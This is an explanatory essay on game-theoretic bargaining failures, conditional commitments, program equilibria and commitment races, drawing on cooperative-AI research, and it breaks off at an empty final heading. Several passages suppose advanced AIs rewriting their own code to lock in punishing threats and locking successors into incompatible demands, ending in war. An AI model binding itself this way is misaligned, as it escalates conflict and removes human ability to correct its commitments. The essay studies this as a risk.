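# Commitment and safe Pareto improvements: how agents in conflict can all gain without shifting bargaining power

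## Why do agents in conflict miss outcomes that both would prefer?

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever strategies they had meant to use. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and researchers in cooperative AI have also taken it up. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes that field's subject as situations in which agents could make themselves jointly better off but cannot easily do so. Standard examples are war and lawsuits that both parties would have done better to settle. Sensible agents can get into such situations, and safe Pareto improvements are meant to help.

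### Payoffs, equilibria and the game of Chicken

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player values each outcome. A pair such as (3, 1) lists the first player's payoff, then the second's. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and the efficient outcomes form the Pareto frontier. An efficient outcome can be unfair, since an outcome that gives everything to one side is efficient if any change would leave that side worse off.

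A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by switching while the others stay put. Some games have several, and Chicken is the best-known case. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
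| Driver 1 goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If driver 2 swerves, driver 1 does best to go straight, getting 3 instead of 2. If driver 2 goes straight, driver 1 does best to swerve, getting 1 instead of 0. The same is true for driver 2, so (3, 1) and (1, 3) are both equilibria. Both are efficient, but driver 1 prefers the first and driver 2 the second. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call a game like this a bargaining problem, meaning that it has several efficient equilibria and the players' preferences over them conflict.

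With these payoffs, a driver expects to do better by going straight if they think the other is more than 50% likely to swerve. If both drivers think so, they crash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this miscoordination: each player does their part in an efficient equilibrium, but not the same one. Drivers can crash even when their beliefs are correct. In Chicken's third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability one half, so they crash one time in four.

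### The Costly War game

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) illustrates the problem with a negotiation called the Costly War game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, have to divide a territory worth 100, and any split is possible. If they fail to agree, they fight a war with an expected payoff of −50 for each. Even a country that gives up the whole territory gets 0, which is 50 better than fighting, so every possible division is a Pareto improvement on war.

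A country's demand is the share it insists on, even at the risk of war. A bargaining failure occurs when the demands are incompatible, which here means they add up to more than 100. Bargaining power is a country's ability to get favourable terms, and it depends on what each side demands and what each side loses if there is no deal. The "default" is how the countries would have played if nobody had proposed changing the game.

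Communication closes before the bargaining starts, so each country commits to a policy without knowing the other's. Aliceland could commit to fighting unless it gets the whole territory. Whether this all-or-nothing demand is reckless depends on what Aliceland believes about Bobbesia. Suppose Aliceland thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Bobbesia will yield to an all-or-nothing demand but otherwise insist on the whole territory itself, and a 10 percent chance that Bobbesia will never yield. The all-or-nothing demand is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 85 to Aliceland. Insisting on half leads to war in either case and is worth −50, while yielding is worth 0. The all-or-nothing demand beats yielding whenever Aliceland puts the chance that Bobbesia will give way above one third.

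Bobbesia may reason the same way about Aliceland. Then both countries make the all-or-nothing demand, each is wrong about the other, and each gets −50.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a reason to expect a counterpart who will give way, using a parallel example in which two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. An assistant could insist on its own favourite time unless its opponent will not budge. This policy takes advantage of anyone who yields and avoids a clash with anyone who doesn't, so a player might well expect a clever counterpart to choose it. The best reply to this policy is to refuse to budge.

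The war between Aliceland and Bobbesia is a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given that player's own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. Let sᵢ be player i's strategy, Uᵢ player i's payoff, and βᵢ the probabilities player i assigns to the other player's possible strategies sⱼ. Strategies and beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if, for each player i, sᵢ maximises the expected value of Uᵢ(sᵢ, sⱼ) when sⱼ follows βᵢ. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy must be best against what the other player actually does. The mutual all-or-nothing demand is not a Nash equilibrium, because either country could raise its payoff from −50 to 0 by yielding.

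Subjective equilibrium is a weak concept because a great many strategies qualify if the agents' beliefs are strange enough. The Costly War game shows that agents who calculate correctly can end up at war, but not how often they will.

### Why a fair split does not settle the matter

Dividing the territory equally is a natural remedy in a symmetric game, where the two sides could swap places without changing anything, but players with wrong beliefs about each other may still not settle on it. Stastny and colleagues note that every impartial standard of fairness selects the same outcome in such games, provided that the players can act on a shared coin toss. The two sides are usually in different positions, though, and the standards can then select different outcomes.

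In one example, two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach, the payoffs are (4, 1). If both go to Stravinsky, they are (2, 2), and if they split up, both get nothing. Someone who wants the largest total will choose Bach, where the payoffs add up to 5 rather than 4. Someone who wants the worse-off person to get as much as possible will choose Stravinsky, where that person gets 2 rather than 1. Someone who wants to maximise the product of the payoffs will toss a fair coin to pick the concert, since the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 multiply to 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4. All three choices are efficient, and each follows from a respectable principle.

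The product rule comes from John Nash. If V₁ and V₂ are the payoffs from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ the payoffs without one, the Nash solution is the deal that maximises (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂). In the Costly War game, it gives each country 50. It also reflects bargaining power. If war cost Aliceland only 30 but still cost Bobbesia 50, the Nash solution would give Aliceland 60 and Bobbesia 40.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which selects the efficient deal that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the original Costly War game, this also comes to 50 each. But if Bobbesia can use at most half the land, so that its payoff never rises above 50, the Nash solution stays at (50, 50) while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (70, 30). Each country then gets 80 percent of its largest possible gain over war (120 out of 150 for Aliceland and 80 out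 of 100 for Bobbesia).

Bobbesia can object that the equal split is still available and that the game has lost only outcomes nobody was going to choose. Aliceland can reply that Bobbesia now has less to hope for and should get less. Bobbesia's objection rests on the principle of independence, under which deleting unchosen options should not change the agreement. Kalai and Smorodinsky built their rule on monotonicity instead, under which a player should not lose when the possibilities expand in that player's favour. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that, among solutions that meet the usual basic requirements, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity, so none satisfies both. If Aliceland insists on 70 and Bobbesia on 50, the demands add up to 120, and the countries go to war even though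 each wants only what is fair.

Stastny and colleagues observed something similar in machine-learning experiments. They trained simple agents in pairs, then made agents from separate training runs play each other. These agents typically cooperated in games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does). In asymmetric bargaining problems, their results fell a little when both followed the same standard of welfare and sharply when their standards differed. The games were tiny, but each player had full knowledge of the other's payoffs, so ignorance of those payoffs cannot explain the failures.

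The researchers also built a more flexible agent, which accepted a set of standards and switched when it detected that its counterpart was following a different one. In the repeated concert game, two such agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no standard in common. But flexibility could also be a disadvantage, because an agent that accepted two standards ended up playing by its counterpart's standard when the counterpart accepted only one.

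### Fearon's puzzle

Political scientists study the same problem in war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observed that war is costly for both sides, so some settlement should be better for both. Suppose states A and B dispute an issue they can divide in any proportion, with x as A's share and 1 − x as B's. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B. If both states are risk-neutral, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A therefore prefers any x above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any x below p + c_B, so both prefer every division between those two points to war. This bargaining range has width c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

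In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum, which is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30. Any split that gives each at least $31 therefore leaves both better off than fighting. But if each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Fearon does not think such mutual optimism explains war by itself. He argues that rational states with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so we still have to explain what stops them from sharing what they know.

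He finds three answers that are logically sound:

- States have private information about their strength or resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it.
- States cannot credibly commit to a deal that one of them would later want to break.
- The thing in dispute does not admit of division.

Fearon considers indivisibility the least convincing explanation. Even when states dispute something that looks indivisible, such as who should take the Spanish throne in the quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War, they can in principle pay each other, bring in other issues or draw lots. Mafia families apparently drew lots for construction contracts. If states don't use such methods, the reason probably lies in domestic politics or elsewhere, not in the nature of what they are disputing.

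The Costly War game does not fit neatly under any of these headings. The land is perfectly divisible, each country knows the other's payoffs, and commitments hold, but each country fixes its policy without knowing the other's. Fearon assumes that rational agents with the same information share the same beliefs. Macé and colleagues drop this assumption, arguing that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different prior beliefs or reason differently with limited computing power. If they are right, greater intelligence does not guarantee that agents will avoid bargaining failure.

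Each country would rather have any deal than a war, but two fears keep them from protecting themselves against war. The first is that conceding will leave them worse off, since a country that shows it will settle for less invites the other to ask for more. The flexible agents in the experiments similarly ended up with their counterparts' terms. Macé and colleagues therefore allow that a player may accept some risk of war to improve its bargaining position.

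The other is the fear that making conflict milder will leave one side worse off. Suppose the two countries arrange that a failed negotiation will lead to something milder than war, worth −10 to each instead of −50. Neither can lose by this, and both may gain, as long as their demands stay the same. But a milder conflict can make Bobbesia more willing to risk an all-or-nothing demand. When failure meant war, Bobbesia did better to yield unless it thought the chance that Aliceland would give way was above one in three. Now the demand is worth the risk if that chance is above one in eleven, so Aliceland may face a demand that Bobbesia would not have dared to make before.

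## What can agents achieve with commitments that depend on each other?

A country that fears its concessions will only invite larger demands can make them conditional on what the other side does. If it promises "we will disarm if you disarm", it loses nothing when the other side keeps its weapons, whereas promising "we will disarm" could leave it much worse off. Either promise is a commitment only if something holds the country to it, which Dafoe and colleagues call a commitment device. The device can be a penalty for breaking the promise, or it can remove the option of breaking it, as when an invading army burns its boats.

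### Kinds of commitment

An unconditional commitment fixes an agent's action whatever others do, while a conditional commitment makes the action depend on what others do or on events. Commitments also differ in who must agree to them. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, but a multilateral commitment takes effect only when several agents consent. A large firm that adopts a technical standard in the hope that others will follow makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price makes a unilateral, conditional one. A legal contract is multilateral because it binds neither party until both have signed.

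Several unilateral commitments can have the same effect as a multilateral one when each depends on the others. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states commit to giving their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same commitment. Each state decides for itself whether to join, and none risks being the only one to change its rules.

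The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the condition matters. In the version from the podcast interview AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), each player can either raise the other's payoff by 3 (cooperate) or raise their own by 1 (defect). Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 4. Defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff whatever the other does, so self-interested players both defect.

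Suppose player 1 makes a binding promise to cooperate. Player 2 can get 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting, and so defects. The promise has cut player 1's payoff from 1 to 0. Suppose instead that player 1 promises to cooperate if and only if player 2 does. Player 2 then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so player 2 cooperates and both get 3.

This works well when one player makes the promise and the other responds to it. If both make conditional promises at once, the promises may not determine what happens. When both players promise to match the other's action, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor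 by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, use promises of this kind and add a rule for when the promises alone don't determine the outcome. If the promises fit several outcomes and one of them is best for everybody, the players get that one. So two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who each promise to match the other's action both cooperate. If the outcome is still undetermined, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game.

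Kalai and colleagues avoid the circularity by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of the resulting action. They imagine a divorcing couple who face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Each lawyer's type is settled before the negotiation starts, so the two types always determine what the lawyers will do. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, both get the cooperative payoff. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer makes the other lawyer aggressive too, and ends up worse off.

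### Program games

Computer programs make this idea precise. Take an ordinary game, the base game, in which player i has a set of actions Aᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ. In the program game built on it, player i chooses a program pᵢ from a set Pᵢ instead of choosing an action. The program receives the other player's source code and returns an action, so it is a function from Pⱼ to Aᵢ. The players submit their programs simultaneously. Player 1's action is then p₁(p₂), player 2's is p₂(p₁), and player i's payoff is

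Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. The standard theory assumes that every program eventually stops and returns an action, since otherwise the payoffs would be undefined.

It also assumes that each program can read all of the other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call this a strong assumption, because outsiders can often query an AI system without seeing its internal workings. In their simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, programs could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium when they had more information about each other.

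Some real commitments come fairly close to the model. Oesterheld suggests that a charity could publish the code it uses to allocate donations, and he compares a country's laws and constitution to source code that other governments can read. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain, are a more literal case, but they can give one party an advantage that nobody has in a program game. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that whoever orders the transactions can see other people's commitments first and profit by inserting a transaction just before or after them.

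### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The oldest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it through four separate works, from McAfee's in 1984 to the one in which Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Adding this copy-matching program to the two simplest programs gives a larger payoff table:

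| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy-matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Always defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Copy-matcher | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the copy-matcher, each gets 3. If player 1 switches to any other program, including one not in the table, the two programs' code will no longer match, so player 2's copy-matcher will defect. Player 1 then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, and the same is true for player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is stable here even though it is not an equilibrium of the base game. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because no program can get more than 1 against one that always defects.

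The copy-matcher's weakness is that it compares text rather than behaviour. One programmer might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both programmers want the same thing, but their programs defect against each other. An extra space in one program would have the same effect. The players could agree on the exact code beforehand, but this is hard if they write complicated programs independently or at different times.

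Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. On the AXRP podcast, Oesterheld described an early tournament in which programs checked whether their opponents' code contained particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the words and defected anyway. A programmer could also supply a list of acceptable partners, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that someone would have to decide in advance who belongs on it. They wanted programs that could work out whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

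### Programs that look for a proof

To do this, a program can look for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. A simple version cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". This is easy to prove when the other program is a copy, because both halves of the statement describe the same behaviour. An extra space in the other program's code makes the proof only slightly longer.

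Barasz and colleagues study a more direct program, which they call FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this seems impossible because each needs a proof about a program that also needs a proof before it cooperates. They can do so because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

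The theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for reasoning about whole numbers. Let φ be any statement the system can express, and write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in this system". One might expect the system to be able to show that □φ implies φ for every φ, since this only amounts to trusting its own proofs. Löb's theorem says that it can show this only when it can also prove φ itself:

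If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself if it finds a proof of φ. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs can differ. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A proof of B makes the first program cooperate, and a proof of A makes the second cooperate. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both statements true. By Löb's theorem, this implies that "A and B" is provable, so both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that this argument works even for programs in different programming languages, and for some that use different formal systems.

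If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing FairBot therefore gets at most 1 by defecting and at most 3 by cooperating, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

The outcome depends on which statement the program tries to prove. A program could instead defect if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The same logic applies with cooperation and defection swapped, so two such programs find a proof that both will defect, and each gets 1.

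FairBot as defined has unlimited time to search for a proof, which no real program has. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to programs that give up after checking all proofs up to some length. Two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since written out the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

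Another complaint about FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates.

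In practice, the obstacle is finding the proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. FairBots provably cooperate with each other because their code is simple to reason about.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program that cannot prove what its opponent will do may still be able to find out by running the opponent's code. The obvious program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. But if both players submit this program, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever.

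In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a small change that stops the loop. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 5 percent, the chain contains 20 programs on average, and the chance that it contains more than 100 is about 0.6 percent. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on up the chain, so both players cooperate every time.

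Could a player do better by submitting something else? Suppose the new program cooperates with probability q when it faces Oesterheld's. It gets the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it cannot behave well in one and badly in the other. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the other player's expected payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] + (1 − q).

With ε at 5 percent, this comes to 1.15 + 1.85q. A program that always defects gets 1.15, and one that always cooperates gets 3. Defecting lets the player gain a little from the occasional unconditional cooperation, but they lose much more than they gain.

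Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. His program can respond to an opponent whose code is hard to understand, as long as it can run that code, and it responds identically to any two programs that behave the same way. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that if one player submits this program and the other submits a proof-based FairBot, the programs cooperate and neither player gains by switching to a different program.

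The method can fail with three players. A program that simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is nearly two for small ε, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number of rounds and simulate the others as if they were at earlier rounds, so every branch ends.

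### The commitment folk theorem

Commitments can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond as well as they can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any individually rational payoffs that the players could reach by choosing or randomising independently. The proof extends copy-matching so that each program plays its part of the chosen outcome against a copy of itself and punishes any other program.

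Game theorists call a result of this type a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it. Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger version. For any finite two-player game, there is a single set of commitment devices whose equilibria cover every individually rational outcome, including those that require a joint lottery. Each player can still choose to play the original game without committing.

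The joint lottery matters in a game called fight-or-relinquish. If both players fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. When a coin toss decides who gives way, each player gets 5 on average. Without a shared coin, the best equal result comes from each player fighting with probability 5/8, which gives each an average of only 3⅛.

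To run the lottery without a referee, each player submits a description of the lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the device adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. For example, if the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3. If the lottery assigns everything below 0.5 to player 1, player 2 has to give way. If one player picks their number uniformly at random, the other cannot rig the draw, because every fractional part is equally likely whatever number the other submits. If the descriptions differ, each player takes their fallback action, chosen to hold the other to the minimax payoff.

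The more robust programs sometimes support fewer outcomes than exact matching does. With a shared source of random numbers, the programs of Cooper and colleagues can support every outcome that gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues also show that without a shared source, simulation cannot support every outcome that exact matching can.

With so many possible equilibria, the ability to commit turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a bargaining problem. In one equilibrium, player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates only 60 percent of the time, so player 1 gets 1.8 and player 2 gets 3.4. Player 1 accepts this because player 2's program will always defect if player 1 submits any other program, which would leave player 1 with at most 1. This outcome is as efficient as mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, but player 2 does better in it at player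 1's expense.

Kalai and colleagues recognise this and give the example of a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If the two cannot talk, it is hard to see how they would pick the same contract. The researchers think ordinary conversation would probably be enough for them to agree on one. They also mention stocking the office only with fair contracts, but then somebody has to decide what is fair, and the concert example showed that reasonable standards can conflict.

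### The Scheduling Game

The example of the two AI assistants arranging a meeting, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, shows how badly this can go. There are three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants name the same one:

| | Player 2 names slot 1 | Player 2 names slot 2 | Player 2 names slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 names slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
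| Player 1 names slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 prefers slot 1 and player 2 prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet at any time than not at all. Each submits a program that can read the other's code. The program "always slot 1" names slot 1 whatever the other program's code is. Player 2 could submit a conditional program that names slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise.

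Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit this conditional program with probability q, and "always slot 2" otherwise. "Always slot 1" gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3q. If player 1 submits any other program, player 2 names slot 2 in both cases, so player 1 gets at most 1. Player 1 therefore does best with "always slot 1" if q is above one third. Player 2 may think the same about player 1 and submit "always slot 2". The programs then read each other but still name different slots, so both players get 0.

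They would have done no better if both had submitted the conditional program. Neither would have recognised the other as an opponent that never moves, so each would have named its own favourite slot.

The folk theorem does not rule this out, because it describes equilibria and the players are not in one. If player 1 had known that player 2 would submit "always slot 2", player 1 would have accepted slot 2 and received a payoff of 1. A program can respond to the other player's code, but each player must choose a program without knowing what the other will submit. Slot 3 was also available and would have given both players a payoff of 1. The renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues propose can fall back on an outcome like this when the players' demands are incompatible, provided that both players have submitted programs that accept it.

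## How can the ability to commit make conflict worse?

In the Scheduling Game, either player could have avoided the clash by waiting to see what the other submitted. But waiting lets the other player commit first, which can be a big advantage for that player. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. If one side knows that the other cannot back down, it has to back down itself.

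### The power to bind oneself

Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows this. The buyer announces a limit of $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would now cost $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

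In Chicken, the equivalent is to throw your steering wheel out of the window. Driver 2 sees that driver 1 can only go straight, so driver 2's best option is to swerve, which gives driver 1 the better outcome. This works even if driver 1 is no stronger or cleverer than driver 2. Schelling noted that American negotiators could hold a firmer position when the law constrained them and Congress would not meet in time to change it.

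This tactic works only if the commitment is hard to undo, since the seller could otherwise pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The other side also has to see the commitment clearly. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that in most games where the two sides' interests are not directly opposed, the first mover's ideal commitment loses value if the other side is even slightly unsure what it is. The ideal commitment demands so much that the other side only just prefers to comply, and a small misreading can lead it to refuse, so the first mover does better by asking for a little less.

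### Commitment races

Schelling also saw that the tactic can fail when both sides use it. Suppose two people bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer as soon as they sign it. Each learns of the other's offer only when the letter arrives, so they may sign incompatible offers. In Chicken, both drivers may throw out their steering wheels before either sees the other do it.

Suppose that two drivers will both swerve if they both keep their steering wheels. Throwing the wheel away then has the same payoffs as going straight, and keeping it has the same payoffs as swerving, so the drivers are already playing Chicken when they decide whether to throw their wheels away.

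Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents have a reason to commit as soon as possible if they choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it cares enough about its reputation. It therefore wants to bind itself before it learns that someone else has. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each can gain by committing a little sooner than the rest, so they may commit with hardly any thought.

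In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs think about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up in all-out war. As in the dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia, the two standards can differ, so one AI could make a demand that it considers fair but that the other has bound itself to punish.

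People seldom carry out devastating threats today, but Kokotajlo thinks the same may not be true of AIs. He argues that an AI could change its own code to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and could more easily prove that it had done so. Some AIs might also be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he presents his claims as strong but weakly held.

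### Two demands for 60 percent

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a case that doesn't depend on hasty thinking. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 percent of it. Each AI can verify that the other has done this only after a delay. If both act during that delay, their successors together demand 120 percent and neither can back down.

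Each AI may have had good reason to take the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a clash leaves both with nothing, that an AI facing a locked-in demand accepts the remaining 40 percent, and that the two split the resource equally if both hold off. Let r be the probability that the other AI locks in its demand during the delay. Locking in yields an expected 60(1 − r) percent of the resource, while holding off yields 40r + 50(1 − r) percent. Locking in is better whenever r is below 20 percent. If both AIs estimate r at 10 percent, both lock in their demands and get nothing.

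Faster verification might not help. A shorter delay leaves less time for a clash, but it also lowers r, which makes locking in look safer.

The AIs could avoid the clash if each made a conditional commitment to demand 60 percent but withdraw if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out that an AI with this condition can be exploited, because a counterpart that knows it will withdraw can safely make a high demand. Each AI may therefore leave the condition out.

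With the same numbers, two AIs that both include the clause can get 50 each. If only one includes it, that AI gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither does, both get nothing. They faced the same payoffs before the clause was available. The promise "I will cooperate if you do" works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it punishes a player who doesn't reciprocate, whereas "I will withdraw if our demands clash" rewards such a player.

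### When it pays not to look

An agent with a withdrawal clause loses out because it responds to what it learns. It might have done better if it could not learn about the other side's commitment and the other side knew this. Schelling observed that a bargainer known to be unreachable may have the advantage, because no message can deter them from making their own commitment. In Chicken, driver 1 gains nothing by throwing away the wheel if driver 2 is visibly blindfolded.

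In bargaining, unlike in a decision made alone, an opponent may change its demands because it expects you to find out about them and respond. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can always ignore an unhelpful forecast, and reading it does not change the weather.

Kokotajlo defines committing "first" by what each agent has learned, which may differ from the order in time. Suppose A works out on Thursday that B will make an unconditional demand on Friday, so A gives way. B has moved first in this sense, although A acted a day earlier. An agent can therefore weaken its own position just by thinking carefully about its opponent, so it may decide to stop thinking and commit before it learns enough to be intimidated.

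Ignorance protects an agent only if its opponent knows about it in time to back down. If both agents put on blindfolds and drive straight, neither finds out about the danger until they crash.

### Choosing a policy before the facts are in

Updateless decision theory offers a way to gain information without becoming easier to bully. An agent that follows it chooses the policy that seemed best before it received any information, and keeps to that policy whatever it learns. The usual example is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if it concludes that you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 ×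 100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays.

An updateless driver in Chicken could adopt the policy of going straight even against someone who has thrown away their steering wheel. An opponent who foresees that throwing out the wheel won't make the driver swerve has no reason to do it. In a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that such an agent never needs to remain ignorant of anything, because it responds to news in the way its past self would have wanted.

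Martín Soto, who wrote the essay, agrees that updateless agents can learn, but objects that they still have to decide in advance which facts their actions will depend on. An agent that responds to its opponent's commitments can avoid some clashes, but it may be easier to exploit than an agent that ignores them. The better policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which may differ between agents. Two updateless drivers who each expect the other to give way may both adopt the policy "go straight whatever I see". They could then crash even after seeing each other throw out their steering wheels.

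One participant in the discussion suggested a compromise in which agents respond to the results of their own reasoning but treat observations updatelessly. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by its own standards. Soto replied that other agents might not follow the same rule and might exploit those that did.

Yudkowsky answers the fear of information well, but he does not show how two agents with different beliefs can choose compatible policies. Updatelessness may also make the race to commit more urgent. As Kokotajlo notes, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has a strong incentive to do it early. But an agent that does it earlier knows less about the situations in which those commitments will apply.

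### A delay before commitments bind

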